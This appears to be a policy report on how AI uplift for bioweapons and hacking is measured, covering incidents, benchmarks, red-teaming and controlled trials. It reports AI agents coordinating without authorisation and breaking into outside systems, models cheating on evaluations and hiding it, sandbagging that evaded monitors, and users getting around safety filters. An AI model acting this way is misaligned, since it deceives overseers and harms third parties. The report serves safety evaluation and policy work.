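The nearest thing to a public case of AI help in a biological plot comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat uncovered an alleged plan for mass poisoning with a toxin. The main suspect was a doctor who took direction from a handler in an Islamic State affiliate. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged him and two others (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026). The claim about AI comes from a firm called Indago Technologies, which assessed that the doctor used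 at least one AI chatbot for research, along with ordinary search engines (cited in Alexe, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, 2026).

This is weak evidence of uplift. The doctor had medical training and a handler, and he might have found the same information by searching. He had not managed to produce a weapon when police stopped him. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the preparations were generally crude, and a chatbot that helps with background reading does not solve that problem.

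Anthropic's September report contains better evidence, because the company could examine what its users had asked for. It describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use its models.

In one case, Claude's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that could have made a virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments with Claude, but could use only Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and the uplift limited. In a third, a customer of a company that resold access to Claude used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.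 The remaining two cases concerned toxins, and the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from working on new compounds.

It is unknown whether any of this was weapons research. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said he did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's account is safer to rely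 on, because Weber's assumes an intent that nobody has established.

The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which suggests that a foreign virologist using a hidden account is not necessarily developing weapons.

The five cases are more useful as evidence about who might misuse a model. Policies and safeguards have often focused on novices, but these users were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories. A trial with novices would not measure how much such scientists gain. The users also did not depend on one model. One platform, which served dozens of life scientists, used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator regained access within days. A developer that tests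 only its own model, with safeguards on, could therefore underestimate the help that such a platform's customers receive.

### What governments and companies did next

President Trump ordered voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House finished the tests days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches in which AI agents broke loose. But OpenAI's disclosure came seven weeks after the order, and officials were working to the order's deadline, which they met, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dates therefore do not support the idea that the government introduced the tests in response to the breaches.

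The order followed alarm over what Mythos and similar models could do. The government acted on evidence about capability without waiting for an incident. The July break-ins may have influenced the details of the tests, but outsiders cannot check this while the framework remains unpublished.

At least one developer, Anthropic, had also raised the subject before July, in a policy framework dated June that discusses a federal role in catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). The break-ins therefore did not prompt that discussion, though they may have strengthened the case for such a law.

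The link to incidents is much stronger in the guidance that three US agencies published in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Its stated aim is to help developers prevent, prepare for and respond to incidents in which AI systems do not act as their operators intended or authorised. Some of the advice closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, such as limiting agents' access to networks and confining communication between agents to intended channels. The guidance also advises developers to notify the government and affected parties, and to share information with the public.

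The agencies' guidance is about keeping agents under control, and none of it amounts to uplift testing. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank's customers and it obeys, that is not a control incident. A developer could therefore follow the definition without ever testing how much its model would help an attacker.

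Also in October, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that does cover biosecurity. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that it calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The signing came less than four weeks after Anthropic published its biological cases. The timing suggests that the cases may have prompted the accord, but does not establish it.

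In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls on governments to make their own testing of the most advanced models mandatory before release, citing "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and AI's discovery of critical software vulnerabilities. This is the clearest example of incidents contributing to a demand for required tests, but safety may not be Microsoft's only motive, because it competes with the developers that such a rule would affect most. The demand is also for frontier testing in general, so a government could meet it with automated tests and never run a trial that measures uplift.

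### Should requirements wait for incidents?

Incidents are in some ways a stronger reason for new rules than test results, because a developer can argue that a benchmark is unrealistic but not that its agents entering another company's systems was. One company's incident can also prompt others to act. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

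Incidents can also expose problems that nobody designed a test to find. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, but it also learned that they would organise themselves without permission, and that its staff might notice and let the test continue. The biological cases exposed another such problem by showing that specialists were using a service whose filters were aimed mainly at novices.

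However, nearly all the serious incidents were digital, and a biological attack also requires materials and physical work. The break-in at Hugging Face is therefore good evidence about hacking but very poor evidence about biological weapons. The decision to require biological trials should not rest on that break-in or on the absence of a comparable biological incident.

Cyberattacks happen all the time, so investigators can study many small ones before a large one. Catastrophic biological attacks are rare, so waiting for one would be a bad way to find out whether the risk has changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such an attack was 0.2% a year and that AI raised it tenfold, to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without an attack would fall only from about 98% to about 82%. A standard that required tests only after an attack would therefore probably require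 none during that decade, despite the higher risk.

The incidents that become public are not a representative sample, either. Anthropic says it selected the most notable cases of misuse, not typical ones. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic's report appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. The timing is a reason to want someone other than the company to choose what to publish, though it does not make the cases false.

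OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spend a total of six days at its offices. Two of them work for the evaluation group METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and the behaviour had begun in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

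Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because people can run them on private computers where no developer sees the conversation. The published record overrepresents companies that search their logs and are willing to publish embarrassing findings. If testing requirements depended on reported incidents, a developer could delay them by not searching for misuse.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more urgent reason not to wait. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether it will be, but people who argue for waiting are assuming that another warning will come before something much worse happens.

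#### Near misses and agreed triggers

Panjabi suggests that officials agree in advance on an observable warning sign, which he calls a trigger, and on what they will do if it appears. They could then act before a disaster without treating every alarming report as an emergency. He gives an example from 2023, when he worked at the White House and bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already chosen sustained transmission between people as the trigger for a possible pandemic. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and did not alert the president. If they had found sustained transmission, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

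For AI, Panjabi would watch for three signs. The first is someone without advanced biological expertise using a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement, which he pairs with independent red-teaming of models before release. The second is an order for a dangerous genetic sequence that AI designed, which calls for tools to mark and trace such designs. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, which calls for wider screening by companies that make DNA or run automated laboratories. Microsoft similarly wants legislators to authorise a series of increasingly strict measures in advance, from requests for information and further tests to limits on computing power.

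OpenAI's alert of 27 June supports Panjabi's argument. The monitoring tool worked, and staff identified the message board more than two weeks before the end of the period that the outside investigators examined. A rule to stop any test in which agents coordinate without authorisation might have prevented much of what followed. NIST, NSA and CISA now similarly advise developers to set out how they intend to respond to defined scenarios, and to establish criteria for recognising incidents and near misses. They define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The June activity would probably have counted as a full incident under their definition, which does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

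Triggers are harder to use for biological misuse. The flu trigger worked because hospitals were already collecting data that could be compared with previous years. No comparable system records how much AI helps people with dangerous biological work. A foiled plot might provide some evidence, but the Indian case shows that investigators may learn little about how much a chatbot helped, even when they have a suspect and know he used one.

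Two of Panjabi's warning signs, a novice solving an expert's problem and a drop in the experience that dangerous work requires, are forms of uplift. Unless the police or a developer discovers them by luck, detecting them requires testing. He pairs independent red-teaming with the novice trigger, but evaluators would have to start before then, because their results are one of the few things that could set off the trigger. An agreed trigger can then determine what the developer must do about a bad result.

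## Automated tests and expert red-teaming

An automated test produces a score and expert red-teaming produces a judgement, but neither measures uplift directly. To infer uplift from the result, testers must assume that the test covers the problems that stop attackers. They must also assume that a user would know what to ask, could act on the answer, and could not have got the same help elsewhere. Those assumptions are easier to defend for hacking than for biology.

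### Questions for virologists

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built one of the best-known biological tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test's 322 questions cover practical laboratory knowledge, especially how to work out why an experiment has failed. They involve methods that could be used for medicine or misused, but leave out openly hazardous material.

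OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the format. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten.

Specialists find the test hard too. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the questions and 57.8% when SecureBio did, the highest score SecureBio had seen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a companion test about human pathogens, and all 13 beat the reference score for experts by at least 17 points.

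Older question sets are now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight sets and found that several matched or exceeded experts on some of them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public sets, although the VCT was an exception at the time.

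OpenAI uses such questions because an attacker's main difficulty may be learning laboratory skills, especially *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing the work. That is plausible, but the VCT gives the model a clear description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately, and carry out the remedy by hand.

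Whether Astra outperforms experts also depends on the test. When OpenAI asked Astra to correct errors in published laboratory procedures in its own words, it scored 41%, below the 54% that marks a strong expert. On a similar test with unpublished procedures, it scored 48%, above the 36% for a strong expert.

Some newer tests give the model software tools and a task to complete. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models and human experts the same three computer-based biology tasks, with the experts allowed up to five hours for each. Excluding models that refused a task, the models outscored the median expert on all three. They did worst on the task that had no published method.

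Liu and colleagues also checked one task in a laboratory, where an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three attempts worked. The model did better than in simulation, perhaps because a human assistant kept returning error messages until the instructions ran. This is useful evidence that success on a computer test can carry over to physical work, but it covers only one routine procedure, done with a commercial kit, a working robot and someone to set it up.

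### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. The simpler one is a set of challenges in which the model must break into a small, self-contained system and find a hidden string of characters, which the grader then only has to check. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 such challenges at four difficulty levels. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025.

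AISI also estimates how long each challenge would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The estimates are rough, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the challenges and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

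A real attack takes many steps across several machines, so AISI built simulated networks, known as *cyber ranges*. In one, "The Last Ones", the model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take an expert around 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

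Developers run their own tests and hire outside firms to test their models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor in a test on real systems, with the challenges graded by difficulty.

| Test | Reported by | Model and date | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges | Digital Watch | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 71.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6% |
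| "The Last Ones" | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had succeeded |
| FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 86 of 226 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 |
| SRE-Bench, on programs without their source code | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.2%, within four tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.7% |

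By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken both Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5 on "The Last Ones". Scores can also change between versions of the same model. The early version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested could not complete "Cooling Tower", but a later version could. A standard that requires testing should therefore specify which version the developer must test. Otherwise, the developer could report a result from an unfinished version instead of the one it sells.

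### Why hacking scores are closer to uplift

An agent that completes "The Last Ones" has carried out a whole simulated attack, and its user may have only given it an instruction. If a beginner had no chance of finishing the attack unaided, Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts would suggest an uplift of about 60 percentage points on that network. This estimate is rough because, with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

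A similar calculation isn't possible for the VCT, because Astra's 57.8% is the share of questions it answered correctly, and nobody knows what share of novices could do the physical laboratory work with its help.

The hacking figure depends on the test conditions too. AISI's networks are small and have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to one machine. AISI also tests models with the developers' filters switched off, so the results apply to someone who has got round the safeguards or is using an open-weight model. AISI found that leading open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

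The best published evidence that these abilities extend beyond simulations comes from OpenAI. Its security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A skilled person could probably get better results by steering Astra away from dead ends.

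### What experts judge, and why they disagree

SecureBio had three of its own staff red-team GPT-5.5 as part of its April test of the model. All three have doctorates, and they have a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. They spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of the model. They judged how willing it was to answer high-risk questions and how far its knowledge went, and compared it with GPT-5.4.

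They found that the model usually gave general advice on dangerous subjects but withheld practical detail. They concluded that it would probably give novices limited uplift but might help experienced scientists choose a research direction. This conclusion is an informed opinion about uplift, because the exercise had no baseline.

The conversations produced evidence that a fixed exam would have missed. In one, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the expert knew about, so the model could not have copied the plan from a paper. In another, it misread a publication and kept defending the mistake until the expert corrected it. A novice might never have noticed, which is a reason to expect the model to help novices less than its knowledge alone would suggest.

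A different panel might have reached a different view. Zhang notes that red-team results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have. Two of SecureBio's three experts struggled to find the limits of the model's knowledge because it refused questions in their own fields, though it answered fully on subjects further from virology. The team also did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards. A panel told to do so, or given a month to work, could have seen much more dangerous answers from the same model. Panels may also use different standards, because advice that seems elementary to a virologist may be exactly what a chemist lacks.

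Experts are also useful for checking automated scores. On one of SecureBio's computer-based biology tasks, a response from Astra was the first to receive full marks. When SecureBio's experts read it, they found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice.

### Comparing a result with a threshold

OpenAI sets its warning level for the VCT at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra passed this level and the warning levels for two of the three other tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as "High" capability in biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. The 31% comes from the spread of experts' scores and is not an estimate of the score at which harm becomes likely. OpenAI accepts that its conclusion is precautionary and that laboratory trials with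 people might change it.

For the next level, "Critical", OpenAI has no group of human experts to compare with. It set thresholds for three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside specialists, and calls these thresholds preliminary. Astra did not reach any of them.

A model meets the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule this out for Astra. By the September release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The decision still required judgement because the results were mixed. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but OpenAI's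 own experts watched the model break into two hardened products. Giving more weight to the successes was reasonable, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers stopped too soon.

Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tried to define "material uplift", which Amazon's policy left undefined, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They set their criteria before collecting data. Non-experts wrote plans using either a pre-release model or internet search alone, and at least four specialists scored each plan without knowing whether the writer had used the model. If two scores were far apart, another specialist reviewed the plan. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used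 the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

The specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's often enough to pass the study's threshold in all four CBRN domains, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over internet search. Testing the model's answers alone would have flagged all four domains. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological domain and retested the model, which no longer crossed the threshold.

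Gupta and colleagues make the decision much easier to check, but their rule could miss a dangerous change. If the estimated chance of success rose from 1% to 9%, it would be nine times as high, but the increase would still fall short of the rule's threshold of a tenth of the scale. The scores are also specialists' estimates, since nobody could try out the plans.

### Scores that are too low

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it too little time or computing power. AISI caps most of its challenges at 2.5 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models released at different times. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest challenges on every attempt under this cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and thinks recent models would improve further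 with more.

Stronger elicitation can be dangerous. AISI gives models open internet access in some tests because a human attacker would have it. During one such test in July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Evaluators therefore have to balance realism against containment, and a cautious evaluator may record a lower score for the model.

Refusals can also hide ability. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals and incomplete answers counted as failures, and 90% if they counted as successes. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on the scoring rule. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper estimate, which is sensible when someone might bypass the refusals. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for its Critical biology tests.

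A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could underperform without being detected, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. Testers therefore cannot rely on monitoring to rule out deliberate underperformance, although this finding does not show that Astra hid any ability in the tests described here. A developer could produce a similar effect by training a model to fail a particular test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score after such training does not prove that the dangerous ability has gone.

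### Scores that are too high

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known software flaws, even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that leaks into the training data inflated this score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on this version, so memory explains only part of its success.

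Models also cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often did not admit it when asked. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has raised the scores, but a developer close to a release may not want to take the time for manual review.

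Biology tests can also have unintended shortcuts. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the name of a software setting revealed how many options were correct, and some versions of the model detected this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple statistical patterns, without the biological understanding the tests are meant to measure.

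These errors do not cancel out predictably. A safety margin helps if a score is too low, but makes little sense if half the questions were in the training data. Testers have to look for each problem separately, which is a good reason for a standard to require records of how the model reached its answers as well as the final score.

Even a sound test eventually *saturates*, meaning that models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason and may retire two of its biology tests. The best models now complete nearly all of AISI's long challenges, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. On the pathogen test in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. A saturated test still shows that a model has passed a certain level, but it is a poor test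 to name in a standard.

### SecureBio's case for cheap tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts most of these criticisms. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, human uplift studies in laboratories, and incidents and near misses. SecureBio argues that tests of the model are still the best cheap, comparable and repeatable evidence available. Researchers might manage one good uplift trial a year, so people who dismiss the cheaper tests are in effect asking for evidence that nobody can supply before most releases.

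SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in their use, but the argument is sound within limits. It is strongest for ruling danger out, because a model that still lacks the relevant knowledge after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities probably cannot give much help. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

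In biology, however, the leading models no longer get low scores. When all 13 models in a comparison beat the experts, the test cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them or show how much they would help a novice. It is still useful mostly for smaller and older models. Hacking tests leave more room for higher scores, since Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges.

SecureBio proposes using a few trials to find out which test scores correlate with real uplift. If participants in a laboratory trial kept failing because the model gave poor advice about one method, researchers could check whether the next model answers test questions about that method correctly. They could then estimate the new model's effect without repeating the trial. Nobody has yet established such a link, and doing so would require trials that record what participants asked, what the model told them, and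 where they went wrong.

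## Controlled trials with human participants

Researchers have published only a few trials that measure uplift directly, and the results conflict. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with the internet alone. In a study of computer-based biology tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. In the one large hacking trial, the gains were mostly uncertain, and by the time it was published, newer models had surpassed the ones it tested.

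Two older trials tested planning on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI gave 100 participants biological planning tasks and found at most a mild gain from GPT-4 compared with the internet. A RAND exercise found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Neither trial tested whether a model could help someone do hands-on laboratory work.

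### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group.

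From June to August 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no methods, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

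The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off, as well as everything the internet group could use. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks.

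Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%).

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a laboratory), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12.

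Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. Some participants in the AI group might have finished the tasks with more time, although the trial can't show that.

The chat records suggest why the models did not help more. On one task, the AI group sent in its first requests sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, and people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models had helped less, while the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

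The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask people for advice. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The team also registered its main measure in advance, so a funder could not have pressed for a more convenient one later.

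### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The trial found no significant difference, but the published figures do not support the conclusion that the models gave novices no help.

Hong and colleagues report that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.62, or having any effect in between. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, this range means that between about 1.6% and 17% would succeed with AI.

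The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can change such a result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

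After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) and success on the three core tasks together by 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). These estimates are more precise than the measure registered in advance, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the method after the trial.

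The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase. But if a standard required developers to report only whether uplift was statistically significant, it would reward small trials, because a trial with fewer participants is less likely to detect a real effect. Requiring developers to report the confidence interval as well would show readers how much uplift the trial could have missed.

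### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. They used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer computer tasks. Each usually did one task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

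AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an *odds ratio*, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. The ratio of the two accuracy rates, the measure of uplift used in the tax example, is about 3.4. The effect is large on either measure, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio for no effect.

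On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. This comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

On one task set, novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage of using AI. If so, much of the uplift on the other task sets may have come from AI helping novices find the right information. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

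The models often did better alone than novices did with them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. As in the tax example, people did not get all the help a model could give. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, which complicates the advice that novices should be sceptical.

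The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people supplied the written answers, a narrow base for conclusions about novices in general. A few participants found questions from two of the task sets posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of those with AI wrote nothing to suggest they had difficulty getting past safeguards, but many may never have asked for anything that a model would refuse.

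### Two other laboratory results

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The ten participants were Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Their task was to insert DNA into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a harmless substance. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone. The work took about three days.

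Three of the five participants with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the total with AI was four. The published total without AI is three, but the description of the second attempts supports a total of only two. With groups this small, even the larger difference could easily be chance. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which would have narrowed any gap.

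The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. Volunteers with an earlier version of the AI system, which could use video and sound, repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided such mistakes, but reading its long answers slowed volunteers down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should focus on describing how AI helps people and drop formal statistical tests, because people and circumstances vary too much. This makes sense for a developer trying to improve its safeguards, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which requires an estimate of the effect's size. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records show that one trial can provide both a description of how AI helps and an estimate of how much.

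AISI has reported much stronger results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write feasible virology protocols with AI than with the internet alone, and tested this in a real laboratory. In its summary of the findings, the UK government said AI was "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" that had been out of their reach.

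These results deserve some weight, because AISI has tested more models than most outside groups and does not sell any. But AISI says it published a selection of aggregated results, and that it had previously shared its findings mainly with government and AI companies. Hong and colleagues published the number of people in each group, the success rates and the intervals, so outsiders can check their conclusion in a way they can't check AISI's.

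### Why the biology results seem to clash

In the computer study, a novice could get full marks by copying a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory, the novice still had to carry out the model's correct instructions by hand, and a mistake might not show for days.

The headline measures also differ. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over many separate tasks, while Hong and colleagues counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only 12.5% of the time. It is fairer to compare a single laboratory task, such as cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 1.25 times the internet group's. That is still far below the gains on computer-based tasks.

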